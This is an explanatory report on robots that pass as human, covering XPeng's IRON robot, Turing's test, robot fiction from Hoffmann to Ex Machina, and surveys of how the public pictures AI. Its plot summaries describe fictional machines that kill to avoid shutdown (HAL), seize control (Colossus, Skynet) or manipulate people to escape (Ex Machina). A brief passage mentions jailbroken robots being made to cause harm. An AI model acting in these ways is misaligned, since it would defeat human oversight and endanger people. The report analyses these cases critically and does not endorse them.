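# Robots that pass as human: what the public imagines and how it affects debate about AI risk

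## Robots that pass as people, and why they come up in debates about AI risk

A robot that passes as human is a machine that people mistake for a person. Novelists and film-makers have depicted such robots for well over a century, and they now also appear in product launches, news pictures and arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. A common complaint is that this image misleads people, who picture a metal skeleton under false skin and so worry about the wrong things. That may be right, but it is a claim about cause and effect and needs evidence.

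### The IRON demonstration

On 5 November 2025, the Chinese electric car maker XPeng showed a new version of its robot IRON at a company event in Guangzhou. The robot walked on stage like a fashion model. In its launch statement, XPENG (2025) described its approach as "extreme anthropomorphism" and listed a humanoid spine, "bionic muscles", a full covering of flexible skin and 82 degrees of freedom (independent ways for the joints to move). As clips spread, many viewers decided the robot was a woman in a suit. According to KrASIA's *Was there a person inside Xpeng's robot?*, some thought they could see an ear, and the line of a woman's underwear beneath the back covering.

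XPeng answered by cutting the robot open, though accounts differ on when. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* places this in the middle of the launch presentation, and Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* gives the same impression. KrASIA reports that the chief executive, He Xiaopeng, cut it open with scissors in a video he posted afterwards.

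City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* gives the most detailed chronology. On the morning of Thursday 6 November, the day after the launch, He posted footage of the robot's insides, including the lattice "muscles" and the microphones in the head. That evening, at another live event, the company switched IRON on and cut open the covering of its leg. Pandaily's *Xpeng Launches X9 Super Range-Extender EV with Bold Robot Demo* (2025) identifies the event as a car launch that opened with the "dissection". New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* (2025) also puts the cutting 24 hours after the unveiling. This timing makes more sense too, since XPeng had no viral rumour to answer until the clips had spread, and He said the company made the decision an hour beforehand. XPeng's Hong Kong shares closed nearly 9% up that Thursday, before the cutting took place.

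He told the audience, "I hope it's the last time we need to prove it's real." But doubts continued. Dao Insights reported a new online theory that the suit held a person with a prosthetic leg, and one New Atlas reader wanted the fabric taken off the head as well. Then, around the start of February 2026, IRON fell over at a shopping mall in Shenzhen. TechNode (2026) reported a vice president's view that the fall had eased suspicions of a human performer. The vice president has an obvious interest in saying so, and the fall doesn't rule out a human performer, since people fall over too.

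Cutting a robot open does not show whether someone is controlling it remotely. New Mobility News' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025) said that XPeng's demonstrations were tightly choreographed and that nobody had seen raw footage of IRON away from a stage. It added that Tesla introduced its Optimus robot in 2021 with a man in a spandex suit, and that operators still control much of what the real Optimus does. TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) reported XPeng's claim that IRON worked without remote control at the company's November 2026 event, where it walked on, spoke in Chinese and English, and dealt with journalists.

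By then the robot looked less like a person. Adorno (2026) wrote in *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* that XPeng's engineers had meant the earlier look to be "provocative" and get people talking. With production approaching, the company wanted something plainer. Its co-president said the robot "doesn't require a catwalk, or a curvy body", and the company said that clothing it could block sensors and trap heat. XPeng had not sold any units. It had aimed for large-scale production by the end of 2026 and now plans to start in January 2027. It plans to have IRON work first as a trainee sales assistant in its showrooms.

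### Bodies, looks and minds

Whether IRON passed as human depends on how strictly "pass" is defined. In this report, a machine passes when people who have heard nothing to the contrary take it for a human being, through a stated channel (text, voice, video or in person) and for a stated time. IRON does not strictly fit this definition because XPeng had told everyone it was a robot, though viewers refused to believe it. Most of them saw a short video of a figure walking with its head covered. This is decent evidence that a machine's gait can look human for the length of a clip, but it doesn't show whether the machine would fool anyone across a table or in conversation. Researchers who measure passing get very different rates from one channel to another.

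Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a physical body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where two older categories overlap: classical robots, such as factory arms, which have bodies but little capacity to reason, and AI agents, which can reason and carry out tasks but mostly lack bodies. They admit that the term is partly a marketing device. It doesn't imply a human shape. In its launch statement, XPENG counts robotaxis and flying cars as embodied products alongside IRON.

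A humanoid robot is one with a roughly human shape, whether or not anyone could mistake it for a person. A draft vocabulary from ISO (2025), the international standards body, is slightly stricter, defining a humanoid as having a "body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human". It also requires any robot to have some degree of autonomy, and classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device" instead. By that standard, a humanoid that someone controls remotely the whole time would arguably not be a robot, which is one reason the remote-control question matters.

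An android is a humanoid robot made to look like a real person, with skin, hair and a face. *Human—Android Interaction in the Near and Distant Future*, by a psychologist and an AI researcher, defines androids as robots "designed to look and act exactly like people". Real androids have tended to meet only part of this definition. Scientific American's *Android Science* describes Repliee, which the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built with the company Kokoro by taking moulds from a television newscaster, Ayako Fujii. With a wig, clothes and lipstick, it looked almost exactly like her, but it could not walk because the 42 air-driven actuators that moved its upper body needed a compressor the size of a fridge. IRON, by contrast, walks convincingly but lacks a convincing face. Fictional androids usually have both, as well as a personality.

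Much of the confusion starts when people treat having a body, looking human and having a mind as a single property. They are separate, and a machine can have one without the others. A welding arm has a body, a generated face on a video call looks human without having a body, and a chatbot can draft a contract or plan a journey without either a body or a human appearance. XPENG combines these properties when it credits IRON with "ultra-realistic anthropomorphism" in both appearance and "thinking interaction", but a robot's ability to walk well is no evidence that it can plan well.

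"Mind" can mean competence, the ability to reason and pursue a goal, or it can mean feelings and experience. A machine could be highly competent without having any feelings or experience. Someone who finds it absurd that a computer could hate people has therefore not ruled out that it could pursue a goal that harms them.

The best-known test of whether a machine can pass as a person deliberately excludes the body. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a party game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the form now usual, the interrogator questions a computer and a person by keyboard and tries to pick out the computer. Turing ruled out seeing,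 touching or hearing the players because he wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual abilities. Even if somebody invented a perfect imitation of skin, he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in "such artificial flesh". The total Turing test requires the machine to match a person in body and behaviour as well as in words. A chatbot can attempt only the original test, whereas the androids in films pass the total version, often for years and among people who don't know that a test is going on.

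### Kinds of AI risk

People who argue about AI risk often mean different things by it. Some mean present harms, which AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, misinformation and lost jobs. Others mean misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, or accidents, where a system causes harm nobody intended because of a fault or a badly specified goal. Others mean loss of control, where capable AI systems pursue aims people did not intend and nobody can stop them. These categories overlap because "present" describes when a harm happens and the other labels describe how. For example, a scam that uses a cloned voice is both misuse and a present harm.

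Having a body makes some of these risks worse. Perlo and colleagues point to research in which people "jailbroke" robots that run on language models, meaning that they used prompts to get around the systems' safety rules. An attacker could use the method to make a robot detonate explosives or run into someone. Their example of an accident is a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict what will happen next. They also discuss home surveillance by mobile sensors, the loss of manual jobs, and a peacekeeping robot that discriminates by skin colour. They grant that many of these dangers extend those of AI without a body. They say little about loss of control, the plot of many robot films. It has no heading of its own in their scheme, which lists misaligned behaviour (a system acting against its makers' intentions) among the causes of accidents.

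Stories about robots that pass as human can be about different kinds of risk. A robot that turns on its makers is an example of loss of control, while one that lives undetected among its neighbours is an example of deception, where the nearest real harm is probably fraud. Anyone who claims that such images skew the debate therefore has to say in which direction, since they might lead people to overestimate the risk of loss of control or, just as easily, to dismiss it as a film plot.

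### The claim, link by link

The complaint has four links. Fiction supplies an image of AI as a robot that looks like a person. The image becomes part of people's mental model of AI, their working idea of what it is and how it behaves. The mental model changes how they judge risks, and those judgements change public debate, meaning what campaigners say, what journalists print and what lawmakers propose. If any link fails, the complaint fails as stated, although a weaker one might survive. The effect can also shrink along the way. As a hypothetical example, if fiction does supply the image and each of the three later links passes on half of the effect, only an eighth of it would reach public debate.

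Showing that fiction gives people the image of AI as a walking robot would require a count across many stories, including forgotten ones. A list of famous androids would not be enough, because one could also list famous disembodied computers. It would also be necessary to rule out other sources, which can be hard to separate from fiction, as the case of XPENG's robot IRON shows. New Atlas compared the robot to the television series *Westworld*, and a commenter quoted by New Mobility News compared it to Scarlett Johansson in the film *Under the Skin*. XPENG itself said that IRON follows the "Three Laws of Robotics", which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories, plus a fourth law about private data. Someone who pictures AI as a walking robot after November 2025 may have got the image from a film, or from a car company that had borrowed from fiction.

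To learn how people picture AI, researchers have to ask them what they think it is, in their own words or drawings, before mentioning robots. Showing people a picture of an android first puts that image in their minds. Even if people do picture robots, that would not show where the image came from. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who have seen a lot of fiction about humanlike robots with otherwise similar people who have seen little, or, better, assign the viewing at random. They should also study experts as well as the public. Perlo and colleagues note that many of the founding papers on safe AI design use imaginary robots as examples, so experts may picture AI this way too.

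The complaint rests mostly on the claim that the image changes people's judgement of risk, which is also the hardest part to establish. A correlation is not enough, because people who already fear AI may choose films about killer robots. The right evidence is an experiment that shows some people a humanlike robot and others a data centre or plain text, then asks everyone to rank the same list of risks, preferably again some weeks later. The ranking matters because an image could increase worry about every risk without changing their order. A changed order is a distortion only if it moves away from a stated benchmark. The IRON case offers little evidence here because the dispute was about XPeng's honesty. Doubters accused the company of faking a machine, critics called the show a "publicity illusion" to lure investors, and there was far more disbelief and amusement than fear in the coverage.

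Speeches and headlines that mention robots are easy to find, but they do little to show that the image affects public debate. A politician may use the image because voters are already worried, in which case the worry produced the image. Better evidence would show that the image came before a change in what people argued about or legislated on, and that comparable debates without the image went differently. Without such evidence, a record of lawmakers giving the image as their reason would still help, though people don't always explain their own actions reliably.

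## Stories about artificial people who pass as human

Writers were inventing machines that pass as people a century before anyone used the word "robot". The plot has stayed fairly stable since then. A machine lives among people, someone gets suspicious, and a test settles the matter or fails to. The reason for the disguise changes from story to story, and the kind of danger the machine poses varies with it.

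### Olympia, the first robots and the false Maria

In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), a student called Nathaniel falls in love with Olympia, whom his professor has introduced as his own daughter. She plays the harpsichord, dances in perfect time and answers whatever Nathaniel tells her with "Ah, ah!" Other students find her stiff and soulless, but Nathaniel partly deceives himself by taking her silence for depth. He learns that she is an automaton when he finds the professor and an optician fighting over her body and sees black holes where her eyes should be.

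Hoffmann also describes how, after the discovery, real people have to prove that they are human. People who had happily taken tea with Olympia now claim to have noticed clues, such as that she sneezed more than she yawned. The sneezing was supposedly her clockwork winding itself up. Lovers test their real sweethearts by asking them to sing and dance slightly out of time, and to talk in a way that requires actual thought. Some couples grow closer and others quietly split up. At tea parties, everyone yawns and nobody sneezes, to avoid suspicion.

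Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. Čapek credited his brother Josef with the word. The robots in the play are made of synthetic flesh, and a factory assembles them like cars. They look so human that a visitor, Helena, greets the manager's secretary as a woman and cannot believe she is a robot. Čapek plays the mistake for comedy, and the manager explains it at once. The robots later revolt and kill every human being except one builder. They win because they are everywhere and the world economy depends on them, not because they can pass as human.

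In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the inventor Rotwang disguises a metal robot as Maria, a woman the city's workers trust, so that it can mislead them. The robot incites them to riot, and when they burn it at the stake, the metal shows through. The novelty is that the machine impersonates a particular person, which is closer to a scam with a cloned voice than to a robot uprising. For decades, the kind of danger the film showed depended on which version people saw. In the nearly complete 2010 restoration, Rotwang orders the robot to bring down the city and its ruler, so the story is about misuse. In one of the shortened versions, the robot behaves the same way on screen, but Rotwang has lost control of it.

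### Asimov's candidate for mayor

Isaac Asimov wrote his robot stories partly against this tradition. He coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear of mechanical men, and in some of his fiction people feel it most towards the robots that look most human. His Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being, were meant to rule out a revolt like the one in *R.U.R.*

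In Isaac Asimov's "Evidence" (1946), a district attorney named Stephen Byerley is running for mayor, an office only humans may hold. His opponent claims that the real Byerley was crippled in a car accident and built a robot to take his place. Nobody has seen Byerley eat, so a robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, offers him an apple. He takes a bite, which proves little, because his maker could have given him a stomach. When the opponent tries to X-ray him in secret, a device Byerley is wearing fogs the picture. He also refuses a physical examination, as a human has the right to do, and his opponents can't take that right away until they prove he is a robot.

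The only evidence left is Byerley's behaviour. Calvin points out that if he ever harms someone, he must be human, since a robot could not. If he never does, he might be a robot or "simply be a very good man", so his behaviour can never prove that he is a robot. During a speech, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley does, in front of an audience of millions, and wins the election. Calvin later tells him privately that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler was a robot too. Byerley has his body destroyed when he dies, so nobody ever finds out whether he was human.

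In Isaac Asimov's story "Evidence", Stephen Byerley, if he is a robot, hides it because the law would bar him from doing good. The robopsychologist Susan Calvin thinks a robot would make an ideal ruler. The story is an odd forerunner of the killer android, and it shows that not everyone who has imagined a hidden robot has been afraid of it.

### How Philip K. Dick's empathy test works

The most detailed test for identifying androids in this kind of fiction is the Voigt-Kampff test in Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). Settlers on Mars use androids as servants. Some androids kill their owners and escape to Earth, where Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter with the San Francisco police, hunts them down. The newest model is more intelligent than many people, so an intelligence test would be useless. The police use the Voigt-Kampff test to check for empathy instead.

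Deckard attaches a sensor to the suspect's cheek to detect blushing and shines a thin beam of light into one eye to track tiny muscle movements. He then describes a series of short scenes, many involving cruelty to animals, which are rare and precious in the novel's ruined world. In one, somebody gives you a calfskin wallet. In another, a small boy shows you his butterfly collection and the jar he kills them in. The suspect's spoken answer matters little, because an android can learn to sound appalled. Deckard watches whether the body reacts and how soon, because an android has to work out that it should react and so responds later than a human, who flinches without thinking.

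The test works only if every human has the reflex, no android has it, and no android can fake it quickly enough. Dick questions the first assumption early on. Deckard's boss tells him that some psychiatric patients, whose illness has flattened their emotions, might fail the test, and a bounty hunter would then shoot a human being. The company that makes the androids exploits this doubt when Deckard's test identifies Rachael Rosen as an android. It claims that she is a woman who grew up on a spaceship and never learned the usual responses. Deckard almost believes this, but as he packs up, he remarks that his briefcase is made of human baby hide. Her reaction comes a fraction of a second late, which confirms that she is an android, something she had not known for certain herself.

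False alarms are a bigger problem than the novel suggests. Suppose that one person in a thousand is an android, and that the test catches 99% of androids but also wrongly flags 1% of humans. Out of 100,000 people, it would flag 99 of the 100 androids and 999 of the 99,900 humans, so about ten in every eleven people flagged would be human. Deckard's odds are better because he works from a list of suspects, which Hoffmann's nervous lovers didn't have.

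The novel also raises doubts about what the test measures. Phil Resch, another bounty hunter, enjoys killing androids so much that Deckard suspects him of being one, but Resch tests as human. Deckard then tests himself and finds that he has started to feel empathy for some of the androids. The police say they are looking for empathy, but they have no use for this result.

Dick returned to the subject in a talk at a science fiction convention in Vancouver. The talk is usually dated March 1972, but Walsh (1972), in *Science-fiction...comes of age*, a local newspaper article from 18 February, places it that weekend. In the published text, *The Android and The Human*, Dick (1972) explained that he had his machines hide because he assumed a robot with decent intentions "would not need to so disguise itself". This is a poor general rule, since Byerley had decent intentions and good reason to hide,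 and Dick's own androids hide because people are trying to kill them.

Dick now thought the theme was obsolete because people and machines were becoming more alike, without machines trying to fool anybody. He suggested reversing the old plot with a gleaming metal robot that bleeds when someone jostles it. He also started using "android" for people who let others use them as instruments, and he considered predictability the sign of such a person. He was cheered by teenagers who broke petty rules whenever they could, because he saw them as the opposite of androids.

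Three years later, in *Man, Android and Machine*, Dick (1975) returned to deception, describing an android as something generated "to deceive us in a cruel way". But he distinguished androids from humans by their behaviour, not their origin. He counted a person with no empathy as an android, and a machine that interrupts its work to help someone as human. By this definition, the test would be right to identify a person without empathy as an android. That is consistent but alarming, because the patients Deckard's boss worried about could then legitimately be hunted. Barlow (1991), in *Victimized Victimizers*, concluded that Dick never found a definition. Early in his career, Dick had wanted a clear line between human and android, but he kept blurring it.

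### Memory, murder and a tester who lies

Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) adapted Dick's novel and added a storyline about memory. Its androids, called replicants, do slave labour on other planets and live for only four years. The test usually exposes a replicant within twenty or thirty questions, but Rachael takes more than a hundred because her maker has given her his niece's memories and she thinks she is human. Remembering a childhood therefore does not prove that someone is human. In an early scene, a replicant realises the test is going badly and shoots the examiner, a danger that Dick's calculations leave out.

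At the end of *Blade Runner*, the dying leader of the replicants saves the life of the man sent to kill him. Čapek had ended *R.U.R.* similarly sixty years earlier. The last surviving human threatens to dissect one of two robots, each begs to die in the other's place, and he decides that they are the new Adam and Eve. In both scenes, artificial people reveal their empathy outside any formal test, and this shows that they deserve to live.

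The android in *The Terminator* (1984) is not portrayed sympathetically. It is a metal skeleton under living skin, and it only has to pass as human long enough to get close to a target. A soldier from the future explains that earlier models had rubber skin and were easy to spot, whereas the new ones sweat and have bad breath, though dogs can still detect them. The android is the film's most famous image, but the catastrophe in the plot is a nuclear war started by Skynet, the military computer network it works for. Skynet started the war by itself through its control of missiles, without a humanlike body.

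The remade *Battlestar Galactica*, which ran on television from 2003 to 2009, combined the two ideas. Its humanlike machines, the Cylons, come in a few models, each with many copies, and some are sleeper agents who believe they are human. By passing as human, one Cylon seduces a scientist, Gaius Baltar, and through him gets into the computers that run humanity's defences, which the Cylons then shut down. Baltar later builds a detector that correctly identifies a pilot as a Cylon, but he tells her she is human because he is afraid of what she might do, and she goes on to shoot her commander.

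In *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer named Caleb interviews Ava, who has a woman's face and a visibly mechanical body, and he knows from the start that she is a robot. Her maker says she would easily pass as human if Caleb heard only her voice. He wants to know whether Caleb will believe she is conscious even though he can see the machinery and, as he admits later, whether she can use Caleb to escape. She succeeds, and only then covers herself in skin and disappears into a city crowd. Of all these works, the film makes the clearest case that a machine can manipulate someone who knows what it is.

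The reasons for hiding correspond to different risks. Olympia and the false Maria pass because a human wants to deceive others, which is fraud or misuse. The Terminator passes to carry out the aims of a system that nobody controls any longer. Byerley and the replicants pass because they would lose their freedom or their lives if people knew what they were, and the wrong is largely done to them by humans. Rachael and the sleeper agents aren't deliberately hiding, because they believe they are human.

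### Machines without bodies

In other, equally well-known stories, the machine has no human shape. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a calm voice and a red camera lens. It reads two astronauts' lips and learns that they plan to disconnect it, then kills most of the crew using the equipment it already runs, including the life support of the men in hibernation. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands its nuclear weapons to a computer built to prevent war. The computer joins up with its Soviet counterpart, fires missiles when the two governments try to separate them, and then takes over the world in the name of peace.

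*WarGames* (1983), which President Ronald Reagan watched, depicts something closer to an accident. A teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game, and the machine keeps trying to win it with real missiles. It stops after it plays noughts and crosses against itself and finds that some games have no winner. *Her* (2013) has no violence. A lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a warm voice, and is hurt to learn that she is in love with 641 other people.

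None of these machines needs to pass as human, since everyone knows what they are. They are dangerous because their makers have put them in charge of something important, or because they have made themselves important to someone. HAL and Colossus are also easier to read as machines pursuing a goal than as people in disguise, so they arguably depict loss of control more accurately than any android does.

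Films about supercomputers and films about androids that pass as human overlapped in the 1970s and 1980s. Goethe-Institut's *Fantasies, power and humanity* describes a shift from the supercomputers and disembodied voices of the 1960s and 1970s to the part-organic bodies of *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* in the 1980s, and some famous films fit that pattern. But androids had already replaced the women of a Connecticut town in *The Stepford Wives* (1975) and infiltrated a spaceship's crew in *Alien* (1979), and *WarGames*, about a military supercomputer, came out a year after *Blade Runner*.

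### How many film robots look human

*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) provides the best available count of robots on screen, with 108 distinct robots in 134 films and series. It defines a robot broadly enough to include HAL and Samantha. Of the 108, 74 (69%) were humanoid, and 68 of those could interact with people at an almost human level.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) later cited this figure in *Position* while arguing that fiction helps make people too ready to see humanlike intelligence in AI systems. They described the sample as the 134 "most highly rated" science fiction films on IMDb, a film database. But Saffari and colleagues required only a score above 5 out of 10 and chose mostly by current popularity. About a third of the titles came from the five most recent years, and fewer than 6% from before 1980.

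The full list printed in the paper surprisingly leaves out *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *Battlestar Galactica*. It includes Iron Man and Doctor Octopus from *Spider-Man 2*, although the first is a man in a suit of armour and the second is a man with mechanical arms. The entry for *The Terminator* is the android, and Skynet appears only through a 2009 sequel. Other, equally reasonable choices would change the 69%, but many computers would have to be added to turn the majority into a minority.

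"Humanoid" covers both C-3PO, the gold-coloured metal robot in *Star Wars*, and the replicants, which is a more serious problem for estimating how many robots could pass as human. Saffari and colleagues do have a separate category for robots that look like people, and report that it is one of the two most common, along with metal humanoids. They also call an android passing as human "one of the most common puzzles in sci-fi movies", but they don't count how often it happens. There is therefore decent evidence that films usually give robots a human shape, but much weaker evidence about how many of those robots could pass.

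In the study by Saffari and colleagues, 49 of the 59 robots that worked as servants or assistants stayed loyal, which also doesn't fit the idea that film robots usually turn on people. The study does discuss stories in which self-aware machines that humans treat as inferior come to threaten humanity, and Altmeyer and colleagues credit it with showing that this plot is common.

Many of these artificial characters have bodies, and part of the reason is surely practical. A film needs something to show, and an actor playing an android is cheap. Brigitte Helm suffered for weeks in the rigid, pinching costume of the metal robot in *Metropolis*, but to play the false Maria she needed only heavy make-up and jerky gestures. *Her* makes Samantha's lack of a body part of the plot when she finds a woman willing to act as her body for an evening, which is painfully awkward for everyone involved.

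Audiences also seem to like human shapes, at least on screen. *Why we don't always want science fiction technology in the real world* (World Economic Forum, 2015) found that people preferred humanlike features more in fictional robots than in real ones. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Wright, 2022) summarises a study by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues that sorted fictional AI into four types: humanlike characters, rigid machines that don't learn, "buddies" that extend what a person can do, and infrastructure that runs facilities. The humanlike type was the most common, and a human figure helped make an AI seem intelligent. These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them against each other.

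### What the robots stand for

Osawa and colleagues' humanlike type usually works as a metaphor for human beings, according to Wright. Critics disagree about which human beings.

In the oldest interpretation, artificial people stand for workers. Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* a few years after the First World War, set it in a factory and named its robots after forced labour. One critic has linked the robots to the war and the assembly line. Čapek complained that reviewers had oversimplified the play. He considered it partly a comedy, with an ending that showed faith in humanity's survival, but the English version had cut most of that ending.

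Others read these stories as being about slavery and race. An academic quoted in ASU News' *Why seeing robots in pop culture is important* (2021) described robots as a way to think about "what it means to be a master and a slave". *Do Androids Dream* directly supports this reading, since a television advertisement in the novel sells androids by recalling the American South before the Civil War. On this view, Deckard is a slave catcher. The word "passing" also has a racial history in the United States, where it referred to Black people living as white, at great risk if anyone found out.

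Olympia, the false Maria, Rachael and Ava are all artificial women designed by men. The critic Andreas Huyssen argued in *The Vamp and the Machine* that *Metropolis* merges a male fear of technology with a male fear of women's sexuality. This reading fits the famous robots that pass as human better than film robots in general, since about half of the film robots that Saffari and colleagues counted were male.

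Some Cylons are infiltrators who look like colleagues and don't know that they are enemy agents. They can be read as Cold War spies or, given when the series aired, as terrorists. Gioia's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep by Philip K. Dick* mentions two more possible readings of Dick's novel, one relating it to the late-1960s search for authenticity and the other treating it as a protest against the Vietnam War. Gioia's tone suggests that critics could keep producing such readings indefinitely.

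These readings can all be partly right, and they matter for arguments about AI. A slave or an exploited worker has reasons to hate the master. If fictional robots inherit their motives from such people, audiences may expect a dangerous AI to be resentful or want revenge. *Fiction meets fact* likewise notes that science fiction often gives humanoid robots human emotions and intentions. This does not show whether audiences still hold that expectation after they leave the cinema.

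Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked at AI more broadly in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). From about 300 fictional and non-fictional works, they identified four hopes, each paired with the fear of what happens if it goes wrong. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity. They hope for a life of ease without work, but fear becoming obsolete. They want machines to gratify them as companions or lovers, but fear that humans will become alienated from one another. They also hope to use AI to dominate their enemies, but fear that it will rise up against them.

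Passing as human matters most for the third pair, because a lover or companion has to resemble a person. *The Sandman* fits this pair almost perfectly, and the Terminator belongs to the fourth. *R.U.R.* covers two pairs, since people in the play stop having children once robots do all the work, well before the robots attack. Of the fears in these stories, only uprising closely matches the concern about losing control of AI, while obsolescence is close to the current worry about lost jobs. The killer android may be the best-known figure, but the stories as a whole express a fairly wide range of fears.

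### Are Japanese stories different?

Most of these works are European or American. People often claim that Japanese stories about robots are friendlier, and that this makes Japanese people more comfortable with robots. They usually cite Astro Boy, the heroic robot child Osamu Tezuka created in 1952, and attribute the difference to Shinto, a religion in which objects as well as living things can have spirits.

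The contrast between Japanese and Western robot stories has some basis, but it is weaker than it sounds. Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son, then rejects him and sells him to a circus, and many people in the stories mistreat robots. In *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), which is hardly more reassuring than *Blade Runner*, a hacker plants false memories in people's minds. A theatre in Tokyo staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, so the two traditions have been in contact almost from the start. Western film has friendly robots such as R2-D2, WALL-E and the Iron Giant as well as the Terminator.

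Saffari and colleagues can't settle the matter because nearly all their films were in English, and they call the lack of Japanese anime "a huge drawback". Surveys of attitudes haven't supported the claim either. When Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared people from seven countries in the 2000s, Americans, not the Japanese, had the most positive attitude to robots. Friendly portrayals of robots can also be political. Wright mentions the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson's criticism that the Japanese government borrowed sexist ideas from science fiction when it set out its vision of a future with AI.

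## What people picture when they think of AI, and how much comes from fiction

Film-makers usually give robots a human shape, but audiences don't necessarily think of that shape when they hear "artificial intelligence". When researchers have asked people what AI is, what it resembles, or what comes to mind first, the share answering "robot" has ranged from 8% to 37%, probably largely because the questions were worded differently.

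### How many people say "robot"

The earliest of these figures comes from a nationally representative UK survey that Cave, Coughlan and Kanta Dihal described in *Scary Robots* (2019). When they asked people what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. They also asked about eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four gloomy. People knew the ones about automation best, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. The survey is now mostly of historical interest, since it came out more than three years before ChatGPT.

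In the spring of 2020, two American teams asked people what they associated with AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI, and 554 (29%) mentioned robots. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked 1,222 people to describe AI in one word. Of these, 36.7% thought of robots or androids, and another 20.4% named existing technology, such as computers or speech recognition. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* mentions a Polish survey in which the most common examples people gave of AI were a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car.

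Only the Polish answer specifies a human shape. An American who says "robot" could be thinking of a factory arm or a vacuum cleaner. The first word people give is also a poor guide to what they believe when asked a further question. When Nader and colleagues asked whether people thought of AI as having a body, only 16.3% did, while 18.9% thought of it as disembodied and 51.2% said it depended on the context. Since 36.7% of the sample had answered "robot" or something like it, more than half of that group cannot have said that AI has a body.

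Very few people in the survey by Brewer and colleagues mentioned a killer android. Although 11% mentioned some portrayal of AI from science fiction, only 35 people, fewer than 2%, mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. About 3% mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. These figures may be too low, because many people typed only a word or two, and an idea can be familiar without being the first to come to mind. Still, they are evidence against the claim that the public thinks of the Terminator when it thinks of AI.

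The largest and most recent count is American too. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked each person to give the best metaphor for how AI works by completing "AI is like ___ because ___". After removing answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had about 11,800 metaphors, which they sorted into 20 groups with software and then by hand. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10% each, followed by search engines at 9%, and assistants and robots at 8% each.

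Comparing the British 25% with this 8% can't show whether the robot picture has faded, because the two survey questions were different. A metaphor compares one thing with another, so a person who thinks that AI simply is a robot would find "AI is like a robot" an odd answer and may well write "brain" instead. Cheng and colleagues also asked how AI works, which invites people to describe a process. A request for a single word favours "robot", which is short and familiar, and rules out answers like "software that finds patterns in data". The surveys also differ in country, year and how the researchers grouped the answers.

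Shares are best compared within a single survey, and in this one the robot share rose. Its correlation with time across the 12 monthly samples was 0.72, which measures how steadily the share rose, not how much. The robot answers also varied. One person described "an embodied robot that resembles humans", like the Terminator, while another meant a thing that processes information and has no feelings. The data end in August 2024, more than a year before XPeng's robot walked on stage, so the share could well be different now.

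### Scoring how human a metaphor is

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to know whether people were describing AI as more like a person, whatever metaphor they chose. They used a score that relies on pronouns. Take the metaphor "AI is a teacher". The software hides the word "AI" and asks RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in blanks, how likely various words are to go in the gap. It then compares the human pronouns with the non-human one:

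score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.40, "she" 0.20 and "it" 0.03. The human pronouns are together 20 times as likely as "it", and the score is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3. For "AI is a calculator", the model might give "he" and "she" 0.01 each and "it" 0.50. The ratio is 0.04, so the score is about −3.2. A score of zero means the human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. The researchers counted every metaphor that scored above zero as humanlike and calculated the percentage of metaphors that were humanlike.

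The human-likeness score rose by 34% over the period. A separate score for warmth, meaning how friendly and trustworthy AI sounded, rose by 41%, while a score for competence fell by 8%. People more often compared AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant or a child, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

This doesn't mean that more people were picturing androids, because the human-likeness score seems to reflect whether people talk about AI as someone or as something, which has little to do with bodies. A person who calls a chatbot a friend, for example, may not imagine it with a face. Robots came only about halfway down the 20 groups for human-likeness, well below friends, gods and teachers. Animals came near the top, probably because English speakers often call a dog "he" and usually call a robot "it".

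### Where else the robot could come from

Fiction may explain why people picture robots when they think of AI, but another possible explanation is that robots are the kind of AI people can see. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* reports that 90% of people in one survey knew that voice assistants use AI, while only about one in three connected it with online shopping, video streaming or social media. Similarly, in a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, which Nader and colleagues cite, 63% of Americans knew that robots use AI, but only 38% believed the same of computer vision, the technology that lets many robots see. Someone who had never watched a science fiction film might still think of a robot, because software such as a film recommendation system has no visible form.

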